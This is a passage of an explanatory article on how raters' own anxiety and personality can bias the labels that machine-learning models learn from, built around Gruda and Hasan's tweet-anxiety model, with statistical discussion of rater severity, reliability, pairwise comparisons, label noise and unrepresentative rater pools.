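# How raters' own personality and anxiety can enter machine-learned labels

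## What a rating contains, and the study that raised the question

Many machine-learning models learn from human judgment. People called raters score a set of items, such as tweets, essays or chatbot answers, and a program finds patterns in the texts that predict the scores. It can then score millions of texts that nobody has read. Two raters often score the same item differently because a score depends partly on who gives it. For example, a nervous rater may see worry in a message that a calm rater finds neutral. A program trained on these scores could therefore learn something about the raters as well as the texts.

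Gruda and Hasan (2019), at the business school of the National University of Ireland Maynooth, trained a model to score how anxious the writer of a tweet seems. Near the end of their paper, *Feeling Anxious?*, they conceded that the model's scores might also reflect the raters' own personalities.

### A model that scores anxiety in tweets

Over two days in December 2017, Gruda and Hasan collected 10,510 tweets by searching for the words "work" and "feeling". From these they hand-picked 600 English tweets from users in the United States, excluding retweets and replies and aiming for a balanced spread from calm to anxious. Then 604 people in the United States each rated about five tweets, for a total of 3,020 ratings, with four to seven per tweet.

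The raters used a short, six-question form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, on which people normally report their own feelings from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). Here the raters answered for a stranger who had written a tweet. Six raters gave "At work feeling terrible", which ended in an emoji, an average of 3.4, and five gave "Was feeling myself at work today" an average of 1.5. The scores therefore measure perceived anxiety, and Gruda and Hasan state that they did not compare them with what the people who wrote the tweets felt.

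They averaged the ratings of each tweet into one score and turned the text of each tweet into numbers in two ways. One was a list of 300 numbers that summarises the meaning of the words, taken from GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words with similar meanings lie close together. The other was a count of the words, emojis and adjacent pairs in the tweet. To each set of numbers they fitted a ridge regression, which gives every feature a weight and chooses the weights *W* that make this sum as small as possible:

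‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + α‖*W*‖²

*X* stands for the features and *Y* for the averaged ratings. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the ratings. The second penalises large weights, which limits how closely the model fits quirks of the 600 tweets, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A tweet's final score is the mean of the two regressions' predictions.

To test the model, Gruda and Hasan trained it six times on 500 tweets and had it predict the scores of the other 100. The predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the human scores (R² = .49, though a figure in the paper gives .47). The rank correlation was .69, so the model put tweets in much the same order as the raters did. LIWC, a program that counts words from a fixed dictionary, reached only .21 and .49 on the same two measures. All the human scores came from the same 604 people, so if the model had learned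 a rating habit they shared, the test would have counted it as accuracy. Gruda and Hasan then used the model to score 3.33 million tweets by 1,418 users, covering about 18 months per user.

### The admission, and what came after it

Gruda and Hasan write in their limitations section that the raters' own anxiety or personality might have influenced the ratings, and that the algorithm may have "also picked up the raters' personality". They call the point vital and leave it to future research. They still expect the influence to be small, because several raters scored each tweet and the raters were assigned at random, so the same group of five or six people would hardly ever have scored more than one tweet.

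The paper reports no measure of the raters' own traits, so nobody can check this from the published results. The raters filled in an anxiety questionnaire, but only about other people. Earlier in the paper, Gruda and Hasan explain that they prefer observers' ratings to self-reports because highly anxious people tend to interpret information as more threatening than it is, which distorts what they report about themselves. But an anxious rater might well bring the same tendency to other people's tweets.

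Four later papers reused the model without settling the question. *Inferring the Relationship between Anxiety and Extraversion from Tweets during COVID-19* (Gruda and Ojo, 2021) applied it to Twitter users in New York, and *All about that trait* (Gruda and Ojo, 2022) did so again on a larger scale. *Don’t you tweet me badly* (Gruda, Ojo and Psychogios, 2022) used it to study whether company leaders pass anxiety to their employees on Twitter, and *Tweet you right back* (Psychogios, Gruda and Ojo, 2023) studied whether employees pass it to leaders. The 2021 paper gives little more about the raters than their number and country. The other three report no test of whether the raters' personality affected the scores, and do not list this possibility among their limitations. All four papers take into account the personality of the people tweeting, not that of the raters.

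These researchers took precautions about only one characteristic of the raters, their nationality. In 2019 Gruda and Hasan thought that East Asian and Western raters would probably judge differently, so they used American raters for American tweets. In 2022 Gruda and colleagues studied only employees in the United States because the model had learned only from US data. These precautions make sense only if something about the raters, or about the tweets they read, affects the scores.

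### Personality and anxiety

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five. Gruda and Ojo list narrower facets under each:

- Openness takes in imagination and artistic interests.
- Conscientiousness takes in orderliness, self-discipline and a sense of duty.
- Extraversion takes in sociability, assertiveness and cheerfulness.
- Agreeableness takes in altruism, cooperation and trust.
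- Neuroticism takes in a proneness to worry, and is the trait closest to anxiety.

Anxiety comes in two forms. State anxiety is what a person feels at a given moment, usually because of some event; Gruda and Ojo give the example of an employee about to present to colleagues. Trait anxiety is a lasting disposition to feel anxious and to see things as threatening. The difference matters for ratings because a rater's trait anxiety is present in every session, while their state anxiety may be gone the next day.

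### The parts of a rating

Statisticians often treat a rating as a sum. In *Intraclass correlation*, a methods article on agreement between measurements, the sum has five terms, which in plain words are:

rating = overall mean + item value + severity + rater-by-item interaction + momentary error

The overall mean is the average over all items and raters. The item value is how far an item lies above or below that mean for a typical rater. Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score all items higher or lower than other raters do. The rater-by-item interaction is a rater's tendency to score certain kinds of item higher or lower than other raters do, beyond what severity explains. Momentary error is the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the same item again, such as the effect of a slip or a distraction.

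Suppose two people rate an invented tweet, "Performance review at work tomorrow, really feeling it". The overall mean is 2.3, and a typical rater would give this tweet 2.9. Rater A sees a little more anxiety in every tweet than other people do, and dreads performance reviews. Rater B sees a little less in every tweet and doesn't much mind reviews. Both happen to answer slightly low this time.

| Part of the rating | Rater A | Rater B | Average |
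|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Item value | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Severity | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| Rater-by-item interaction | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| Momentary error | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Rating | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A model trained in Gruda and Hasan's way receives only the two raters' average, 3.0. The raters disagreed by a full point, yet their average is only 0.1 above the typical rater's 2.9. That average still contains 0.2 points of rater effect, which is any part of a rating that comes from who gave it. The momentary error happens to cancel half of this effect.

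Nobody could work out the table from the two ratings alone. A researcher needs a rater's scores on many items to estimate that rater's severity, and repeat ratings of the same item by the same person to separate the interaction from momentary error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to language models as raters, but it has one observation for each combination of conditions, so it cannot separate its highest-order interaction from error. Gruda and Hasan's raters saw about five tweets each, which gives little to estimate severity from, and without repeat ratings the interaction cannot be separated from error.

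The interaction between rater and item deserves as much attention as the rater's severity. *Who and What?* (2026) analyzes why people label the same texts differently and concludes that much of the variation may come from how individuals react to certain items, more than from the raters' characteristics or the items alone. Some statistical models include this interaction. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) gives each rater an average severity and a separate shift for each person or thing the rater scores. The variance of those shifts shows how consistent the rater is.

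A rater's trait anxiety could enter through either term, as a tendency to see worry in every tweet or only in tweets on certain subjects. State anxiety is harder to place because a rater who starts a sitting tense will probably stay tense through all five tweets, so the effect can't be distinguished from severity in data from one sitting. Separating the two would require ratings from the same person on different days.

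The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual summary of how much the raters matter. It is the share of variance in ratings that is due to differences between items. *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* gives the simplest version:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + all other variance)

An ICC of 1 means that raters agree perfectly on every item, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing the item doesn't help predict its rating. Gruda and Hasan report an ICC of .69, with a 95% confidence interval from .66 to .72. The rank correlation between their model and the raters' averages is also .69, but this is a coincidence, since the ICC compares raters with each other. In the simplest version of the ICC, 69% of the variance lies between tweets, and the other 31% combines severity, interaction and momentary error, which the ICC can't separate. Differences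 among the raters could therefore account for any share of the variance up to 31%.

An ICC can describe single ratings or averages of several, and averages usually have higher ICCs. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, for example, the ICC of single ratings in the training data ranged from .47 to .78 depending on the essay topic, and the ICC of averages was typically higher. Gruda and Hasan do not say which kind their .69 is, but their standard error of .015 suggests single ratings, because with 600 tweets and five ratings each, the usual large-sample formula gives .015 for single ratings and .020 for averages. The ICC also depends on how much the items differ, and Gruda and Hasan chose their tweets to cover a range of anxiety. Later papers call the 600 tweets "randomly selected", which would make the .69 seem more general than it is.

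The ICC also misses anything the raters have in common, because severity and interaction both compare a rater with other raters. If all 604 people saw too much anxiety in tweets, the excess would raise the overall mean, and the raters would still agree very well.

### What "the model learned the rater" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and a model can do one without the others.

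Raters' own traits can shift all scores by a constant amount. If the rater pool (everyone who contributed ratings) sees 0.2 points more anxiety in tweets than the general public does, the model's scores will be about 0.2 too high. The order of the tweets stays the same, so a study that only compares users with each other is unaffected. The shift does harm when someone treats the score as an absolute level of anxiety. Gruda and Hasan suggest that employers could use such scores to watch for burnout, and an employer who set a cut-off would then flag too many people.

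Raters' bias can also shift their ratings on certain content. If the pool overreacts to tweets about bosses, the regression will give the word "boss" too much weight, and people who complain about their boss will look more anxious than they should, which changes how users rank. Gruda and Hasan argue that the model's errors cancel out over many tweets by the same user. That is reasonable for random errors, but it works less well for errors tied to a subject, since people tend to come back to the same subjects.

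In the strongest sense, the model learns to tell individual raters apart and could predict a 3.5 from Rater A and a 2.5 from Rater B. To do this, it needs some information about who gave which rating. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes models of this type, many of which receive an identifier for each rater and learn a list of numbers for it. Gruda and Hasan's model received only the text of a tweet and an averaged score, so it could not distinguish raters. Any effect of the raters' personality that it learned would have to be a shift, either in all scores or on certain content. Their point that the same set of raters hardly ever recurred is a good reason to think that no small group influenced the model, but it is not evidence against a tendency that most of the 604 raters shared.

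Researchers take three views of the problem. Gruda and Hasan hold that differences between raters largely average out when several people rate each item and raters are assigned at random. A second view is that some of the differences remain after averaging. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a study of hate speech detection, warns that raters' biases can spread into the models that learn from their labels. Supporters of the third view, perspectivism, which underlies datasets such as *P1SCO* (2026), hold that the differences are information about how people read a text, and that averaging discards it.

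## The view that rater differences average out

Gruda and Hasan relied on two precautions, random assignment and several ratings per tweet. Random assignment keeps a model from learning any individual rater's severity, even when each item has only one rating. Averaging the ratings then reduces the noise that severity leaves in the labels.

### Why random assignment protects a model

A regression that minimises squared error tries to predict, for each combination of features, the average label of all items with those features. Since a rating is a sum, this average is a sum too:

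expected label = overall mean + expected item value + expected severity + expected interaction + expected momentary error

Suppose one tweet is about a performance review and another is about lunch. If raters are assigned at random from the same pool, the expected severity is the same for both tweets, and for every other text. It equals the pool's average severity, which is zero because the overall mean already includes it. Severity is then independent of content, so a model given only the text cannot predict it. This argument does not cover tendencies that most of the pool shares, which are the starting point of the second view.

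Some raters still score higher than others, and this still changes the labels. But the changes are now label noise, meaning error that has nothing to do with the features. If *k* different raters score an item and the label is their average, the variance of this noise is

severity variance / *k*

Noise of this kind adds the same amount to the expected error of every candidate model, so it does not change which regression weights minimize that error.

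The argument holds exactly only for an unlimited number of items. In a real dataset, tweets with a certain word may happen to get raters who tend to give high scores, and the model will then give that word slightly too much weight. Whether this matters depends on how large these chance errors are.

### The size of the accidents

Suppose 300 of 600 tweets contain a word that has no bearing on anxiety, and raters' severity has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the scale from 1 to 4. With five random raters per tweet, severity adds noise with a variance of 0.4²/5 = 0.032 to each label. The difference between the average labels of tweets with and without the word then has a variance of 0.032/300 + 0.032/300. The square root of that variance is the standard error, about 0.015 points, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

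| Who rates the tweets | Typical false difference tied to the word |
|---|---|
| Five random raters per tweet | 0.015 |
| One random rater per tweet | 0.033 |
| Five raters for all tweets with the word, five others for the rest | 0.25 |
| One rater for all tweets with the word, another for the rest | 0.57 |

Random assignment reduces the false difference more than averaging does. Going from one random rater to five cuts the difference by a little more than half. Without random assignment, it is about 17 times larger with one rating per tweet, and even with five ratings per tweet it is still far larger than with a single random rater. The 0.4 is an assumption, but the comparison doesn't depend on it because all four figures grow in proportion to it. Each of Gruda and Hasan's raters scored about five tweets, but this doesn't matter either, because chance decided whether each of those tweets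 contained the word.

Labelling projects can lose this protection unintentionally, for example by giving each rater texts on one topic or letting raters choose what they label.

Rater differences average out less well for rare words. For a word that occurs in only six of the 600 tweets, the standard error is 0.07 with five random raters and 0.16 with one. The penalty in a ridge regression helps because it shrinks the weights of features with little data more than others.

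In this example, five ratings for each of 600 tweets cost as much as one rating for each of 3,000 tweets. If the word is in half of the tweets, severity contributes the same standard error of 0.015 either way, but the second option gives the model five times as many texts to learn from. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concluded that in classification, when examples are cheap and labels expensive, it is better to label many examples once than a few examples several times, as long as the quality of the raters is above a threshold. Repeat ratings are still needed to measure how well raters agree.

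### How reliable an average is

The Spearman-Brown formula converts the ICC of single ratings into the ICC of an average of *k* ratings:

ICC of the average = *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

The ICC is the share of total variance that lies between items. Averaging the ratings of *k* raters leaves that variance unchanged and divides the rest by *k*, provided that the raters deviate independently of each other. With an ICC of .69 for a single rater, for instance, the other variance is .31 of the total. Averaging five raters reduces it to .062, which raises the ICC to .69 / (.69 + .062), or about .92.

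That would be the reliability of Gruda and Hasan's labels if their .69 is for single ratings, as its standard error suggests. Reliability would then range from .90 for tweets with four ratings to .94 for tweets with seven. If the .69 is instead for averages of five ratings, the same formula gives a single rating a reliability of about .31.

On the first reading, two raters mostly agree about the same tweet, and five raters produce a label that is nearly free of individual differences. On the second, more than two thirds of the variance in a single rating comes from the rater or the moment, and each tweet would need about 20 raters to reach a reliability of .90.

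The ICC of the labels also limits any model's test performance. Even a model that predicted each tweet's exact item value would miss the noise in the averages, so its expected R² could not exceed their ICC. The limit is .92 in the first reading and .69 in the second. Gruda and Hasan's model reached .49, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its error in either case. The rest must come from the model, which was trained on just 600 tweets and used a crude representation of each text.

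### Comparing items in pairs

Another design removes severity before any averaging takes place. Instead of scoring items one at a time, a rater looks at two and says which has more of some quality. If the rater would have given item *a* and item *b* the scores that the sum describes, the choice depends on the difference between them:

score of *a* − score of *b* = difference in item value + difference in interaction + difference in momentary error

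When a rater compares two tweets, the overall mean and the rater's severity are in both scores, so they cancel. Suppose two tweets have values of 2.9 and 2.5 for a typical rater. A rater who adds 0.3 to everything sees 3.2 and 2.8, and one who subtracts 0.2 sees 2.7 and 2.3, but both pick the first tweet. Severity would cancel even if the raters had not been assigned at random.

Severity can reverse the order of two tweets when different people score them, but not when one person compares both. Suppose two tweets are half a point apart, each is scored by different people, and raters' severities follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 0.4. Severity alone would put the tweets in the wrong order about 19% of the time with one rater each, and about 2% of the time with five raters each.

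Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining First Impressions*, describe a dataset built in this way. It contains 10,000 video clips of people talking to a camera, averaging about 15 seconds and labelled for how the speakers' personality appears to others. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 321,684 pairs. They said, for example, which of two people seemed friendlier, better organised or more imaginative, and whom they would rather invite to a job interview. They could also answer that they didn't know. Escalante and colleagues used pairwise comparisons "to avoid calibration problems", meaning differences in how raters use a scale. *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings*, which presents the labelling method, adds that workers' bias is particularly hard to estimate and correct when many of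 them contribute only a few labels each.

A program then has to turn the choices into scores. The First Impressions team used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each clip a score θ and assumes that

probability that *a* wins against *b* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*a* − θ*b*))

The program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the scale has no fixed zero. This removes any constant shift shared by all the raters, but it also removes any absolute level. The scores can show that one person seems friendlier than another, but not whether either seems friendly.

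Workers can compare clips in pairs without judging every possible pair. In First Impressions, 10,000 clips could form almost 50 million pairs, and workers judged about 0.6% of them, which still put each clip in 64 comparisons on average. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items. Doubling the number of items therefore requires slightly more than twice as many comparisons, even though the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples.

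Narimanzadeh and colleagues combined paired comparisons with Elo scoring, the method used to rank chess players, and tested this against majority voting, in which each rater picks a category and the most common one becomes the label. On subjective tasks, comparisons gave more accurate labels under most conditions. Majority voting also tended to inflate bias. For example, if 60% of a pool of raters would call a tweet anxious, a single random rater does so 60% of the time, but the majority of five does so 68% of the time, and a larger panel would do so more often still. Averaging scores does not inflate bias this way, so using several raters per item protects a dataset better when the project averages their scores than when it takes a vote.

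When people choose between two items, the position of each item can affect their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a study of the human choices that train chatbots, describes an old experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Showing the items in random order turns this kind of bias into noise.

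Raters also still disagree when they compare pairs. No pair in the main First Impressions data had more than one rater, so Escalante and colleagues asked 12 other people to judge the same 100 pairs. The entropy of their answers, a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone agrees, ranged from 0.72 for who seemed more organised to 0.85 for who seemed more imaginative. Agreement was better than chance on every trait, but far from complete. A rater's severity cancels within a pair, so the disagreement must come from the interaction between rater and item, momentary error, and differences in how readily people answer "don't know".

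### Eighteen raters and one rating per text

By contrast, for *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text*, Akrami, Fernquist and colleagues (2019) asked 18 psychology students to judge the personality of people who had written on Swedish forums and news sites. A web tool showed a student a randomly picked text of at most five sentences, and the student rated one of the Big Five traits from −3 to 3. The students rated 39,370 texts, an average of 1.02 times each.

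Random selection of the texts keeps each student's severity independent of content, just as it does with thousands of raters. But hardly any label in the corpus is an average, so the corpus lacks the second protection, and the full variance of severity goes into the noise. With so few raters, their average severity can also differ more from the population's. If severity had a standard deviation of 0.4, the average for 18 randomly chosen people would typically be 0.09 points away from the population average, compared with 0.016 for Gruda and Hasan's 604. This error is a constant shift, so it doesn't change the order of the texts.

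One advantage of the design is that each student gave about 2,200 ratings. Students received texts at random, so a student whose average is well above the others' probably gives high ratings in general. A researcher could estimate this tendency for each trait and subtract it.

Akrami and colleagues trained a language model and a simpler regression on the large corpus, and both learned very little. Their average R² over the five traits was −0.02 and 0.01, respectively, no better than always guessing the mean. On a smaller set they built, with about 2,770 texts and 4.5 ratings per text, the same two methods reached 0.49 and 0.37.

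The result does not necessarily contradict the advice to label many items once, because the two sets differ in their texts as well as in the number of ratings. Akrami and colleagues chose the smaller set from texts that had received a −3 or a 3 the first time, reasoning that such texts express personality more clearly. Clearer texts and additional ratings should both raise R². Each model was also tested on labels from its own set, and testing against single ratings limits the R² that even a perfect model could reach. Akrami and colleagues suspect that many short texts without context contain no definite hints about personality. If so, extra raters would have helped little with those texts.

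Researchers can also do without outside raters. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, point out that people judge personality from photographs so inconsistently that each photograph needs a fairly large number of raters. Instead, they trained a neural network on self-reports from 12,447 volunteers, and its predictions correlated with the self-reports at .24 on average. This removes disagreement between observers but gives up random assignment completely. Each volunteer rates only themselves, so nobody can separate how a person answers questionnaires from what the person is like. If people who answer flatteringly also choose more flattering photographs, the network can learn the answering habit from the photographs.

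### How much random noise models tolerate

Even when the noise is independent of content, a model has to learn the signal despite it. Research on wrong labels gives some indication of how well models do this, though most of it replaces correct labels with random ones, which distorts the labels more than a small shift in an averaged score would.

In an early study of this tolerance, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A neural network trained on this data still recognised over 90% of the digits in correctly labelled test images. Their explanation resembles the argument for random assignment: random labels push the network's weights in all directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all push the same way.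 However, the network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels while keeping the number of correct ones fixed. In an ordinary dataset, each wrong label replaces a correct one. Three papers from 2026 tested this harder case. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model that reads a message and picks an option, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier that counts words and short strings of letters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on three language models trained to tell positive from negative reviews with some of the labels reversed. Cho, Kim and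 Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a language model on preference labels, which record which of two answers a rater preferred. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that makes the preferred answers more likely. The table gives accuracy in percent on each paper's own test, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Clean | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | Source |
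|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option picker | 86.9 | 86.7 | 83.5 | – | 78.1 | Khan and Misri |
| Word-count classifier | 85.9 | 82.8 | 79.1 | – | 66.4 | Khan and Misri |
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | – | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4 | – | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1 | – | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* |
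| Pythia (2.8 billion parameters), DPO | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 | Cho and colleagues |

Most models perform almost as well when up to a fifth of the labels are wrong, but the losses become serious at 40%. With two possible answers, labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so 40% is already close to the limit. The decline is uneven in places, and Llama-2 did better with 30% wrong labels than with clean ones, probably by luck. Khan and Misri also ran each noise level only once for their main model, on messages that a language model had written and labelled.

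The word-count classifier is the model most similar to Gruda and Hasan's regressions. With random errors in 20% of its labels, it lost 6.9 points, twice as much as the larger option picker. Evidence about large networks may therefore understate how much label errors harm a small linear model. However, averages of four to seven ratings should contain much less noise than a set of labels in which a fifth are wrong.

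Accuracy can also hide what noise does to a model. If chance reverses a share *p* of the preference labels, an answer that a share *P* of raters would choose wins in

*p* + (1 − 2*p*) × *P*

of the labels. An answer that 80% of raters prefer wins 74% of the time when a tenth of the labels are reversed, and 56% when four tenths are. It stays ahead as long as *p* is below one half, but its lead shrinks. Wu found this pattern in reward models, which learn from preference labels to score answers. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The margin between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell faster, and was down to half once 16% of the labels were wrong in a small model and 33% in a larger one. Additive noise in an averaged rating doesn't compress the scores in this way, which is a reason to prefer ratings to choices when the size of a difference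 matters.

Some models can also perform well despite a shift in the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models that learn from labels on a scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. The models also learn where each level of the scale ends and the next begins. When the researchers moved labels by one level, the average score on a standard test stayed between .808 and .846, even when they moved every label. The score with clean labels was .843. Performance also matched that of the clean models when the researchers replaced a quarter of the labels at random.

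*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), however, cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that reversing another 10% of the preference labels can lower a trained language model's performance by 30%, measured by how often its answers win against others. That loss is much larger than those in the table, which suggests that small errors in preference labels can have larger effects on a model's final answers.

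The tolerance also depends on the errors being random. Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong option that their models most often confused with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random errors at the same rate, although they note that their way of choosing the wrong options may exaggerate the gap. Cho and colleagues found a larger difference when they reversed labels according to the length of the answers, as if the raters preferred short ones. DPO scored 62.9% with 20% of the labels reversed at random and 54.3% with 20% reversed by length. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels, fell from 64.2% to 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

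## The view that part of the rater survives

Random assignment breaks the link between individual raters and content, and averaging shrinks each rater's effect on a label, but neither changes who is in the pool. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) states the general concern that raters' political beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personality traits, together with the way researchers combine their labels, can bias the training data, and that a model trained on the data then reproduces the bias.

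Measured against the rest of the pool, severity averages zero by definition. But anyone who wants a model to predict how people in general would rate a text needs the general population as the baseline, and a pool can differ from that baseline on average. For a given kind of text,

expected label = population's average rating + pool's mean severity + pool's mean interaction

Averaging cannot remove the last two terms, because it reduces only the raters' differences from their own pool's mean.

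The pool's mean severity only raises or lowers all scores together. Its mean interaction with the content does more harm because it varies with what a tweet is about. A regression gives the word "boss" the same extra weight whether the pool overreacts to tweets about bosses or people really write more anxiously about them, because nothing in the labels distinguishes the two cases.

### A shift that more raters cannot remove

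Gruda and Hasan give "Just not feeling work today" as an example of a tweet that is less clearly anxious than "I feel so anxious at work". Suppose that each standard deviation of trait anxiety leads a rater to add 0.2 points to ambiguous tweets of this kind, and nothing to clear ones. If the pool's average trait anxiety is 0.5 standard deviations above the population's, ambiguous tweets gain

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 points

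Raters also differ in anxiety, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 when each tweet has one rater. Averaging five raters per tweet reduces this noise to 0.09, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.02, but the shift away from the correct value stays at 0.10 however many raters there are.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, argue that raters' characteristics probably matter more for ambiguous texts, because people rely more on their own habits of judgment when information is unclear. D'Amelio, Patania and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Causal Factors of Core Affect Dynamics on Social Participation*, studied ratings of people who had worked on a task in pairs. They describe the rater as an active observer who draws on past experience and bodily sensations, and probably simulates the other person's feelings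 to score them.

D'Amelio and colleagues also warn that one rater's judgments about different aspects of a person may be linked. This matters for the anxiety model because each rater answered six questions about a tweet. The answers to these questions agreed closely (Cronbach's α = .90). Adding them up reduces the effect of a careless answer, but all six reflect the same person's reading of the tweet.

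### How far rater pools differ from the population

The 0.5 in the example is an assumption, but several studies suggest that it is realistic for people who take part in research online. In *Failure to account for psychiatric symptoms*, Ichijo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared volunteers for psychology studies in the UK with national surveys. They recruited through social media, advertisements, a university system and Prolific, a website for paid studies. Although they excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis or on psychiatric medication, only 42.4% of 872 volunteers showed no sign of psychological distress on a standard questionnaire, compared with 75.5% and 80.5% in two national surveys.

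The volunteers had answered during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the national samples had answered before it. Ichijo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 43,094 volunteers who had answered before the first lockdown. Of these, 69.4% had average or high well-being, compared with 79.6% and 84.3% in the national samples. If well-being follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the volunteers were about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations worse off than the population.

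The gap may be larger for anxiety itself. In *Acoustic and Linguistic Features of Impromptu Speech and Their Association With Anxiety*, 31% of 1,744 people recruited through Prolific scored above the threshold of a common anxiety questionnaire, compared with roughly 10% of the general population. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations.

The evidence on Mechanical Turk is less consistent. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* reports that workers were more than twice as likely as a national sample to show depressive symptoms, and that differences in health remained after controlling for demographics. But according to *Psychological Distress Among the U.S. General Population During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, pre-pandemic studies disagreed about whether workers had higher, lower or similar rates of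 depression and anxiety compared with the population. The Association for Psychological Science's *MTurk Workers Are More Depressed*, an article about a 2020 study by Ophir and colleagues, attributes part of the gap to bots and demographic differences. The gap may also arise because people admit to symptoms more readily online than face to face.

None of these studies asked people to rate other people's texts, so they show only that a pool can be more anxious than the population. Gruda and Hasan do not name the platform where they found their 604 raters, so it is difficult to guess even roughly how anxious that pool was.

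### What a model does with a lopsided pool

Eckman and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of an unrepresentative pool of raters. For each of 3,000 real tweets, they calculated the share *p* of 12 real raters who had called it offensive. They then invented a population with two equally common types of people. Type A calls a tweet offensive with probability *p* − β and type B with probability *p* + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30.

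In the balanced pool, six raters of each type labelled every tweet. In a lopsided pool, nine were of type A and three of type B. Both pools therefore gave 12 ratings per tweet, but away from the limits the expected share of "offensive" labels in the lopsided pool is

(9 × (*p* − β) + 3 × (*p* + β)) / 12 = *p* − β/2

With β at 0.30, that is 15 percentage points too low.

Eckman and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on each set of labels and compared its predicted probabilities with the real shares. The average gap was larger when the model was trained on the lopsided pool than on the balanced pool, and it grew with β only for the lopsided pool. F1, a common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no predictions, was almost the same for both. F1 depends only on which side of the cut-off a prediction falls, so a tweet whose predicted probability drops from 90% to 75% still counts as offensive,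 and a project that checks only F1 could easily miss the shift.

The pattern also held for tweets on which the real raters had been almost evenly split. The pattern was not clear for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. For some values of β, the model from the balanced pool had the largest gap, although it seemed to do better on the difficult tweets alone. The simulation shows how a model passes on raters' tendencies, but not how strong those tendencies are in real people, because Eckman and colleagues built them into the simulation.

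### The size of the pool

Even people chosen at random from the population will not match it exactly. A rater's interaction with one kind of content, such as tweets about bosses, can be called a leaning. If leanings have a standard deviation σ in the population, the average leaning of *J* randomly chosen raters will typically be

σ / √*J*

away from the population's average. The table uses a σ of 0.3 points and assumes that all raters contribute equally. Its last column gives the shift from the earlier example, in which the project recruits people who are 0.5 standard deviations more anxious than average.

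| Raters in the pool | Typical chance error in the pool's leaning | Shift from recruiting anxious people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.10 |
| 18, as in Akrami and colleagues' corpus | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| 604, as in Gruda and Hasan's study | 0.012 | 0.10 |

A large pool of raters almost eliminates the chance error, but it does not help if a project's recruiting attracts a certain kind of person.

The table also shows why having the same five people rate everything is risky. Their severity doesn't affect the ranking, since every tweet receives the same five severities. But if their leanings make them see 0.134 points too much anxiety in tweets about bosses, they add that amount to every such tweet's score, and the model learns it.

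When five raters are drawn at random from a pool of 604, their leanings also add a typical error of 0.134 to the label of a single tweet about a boss. This error differs from tweet to tweet, so over many tweets on the subject it averages out to little more than the pool's own 0.012. Using more raters per item therefore makes the labels less noisy, while using a larger pool reduces how much of the raters' chance leanings the model can learn. On this point, Gruda and Hasan are right to be confident in their random sets of raters.

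The headcount can be misleading when a few people do most of the work. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project on sentiment and emotion in Icelandic blog comments, 170 raters gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was only 27.5. The effective number of raters is

1 / (sum of the squared shares of the labels)

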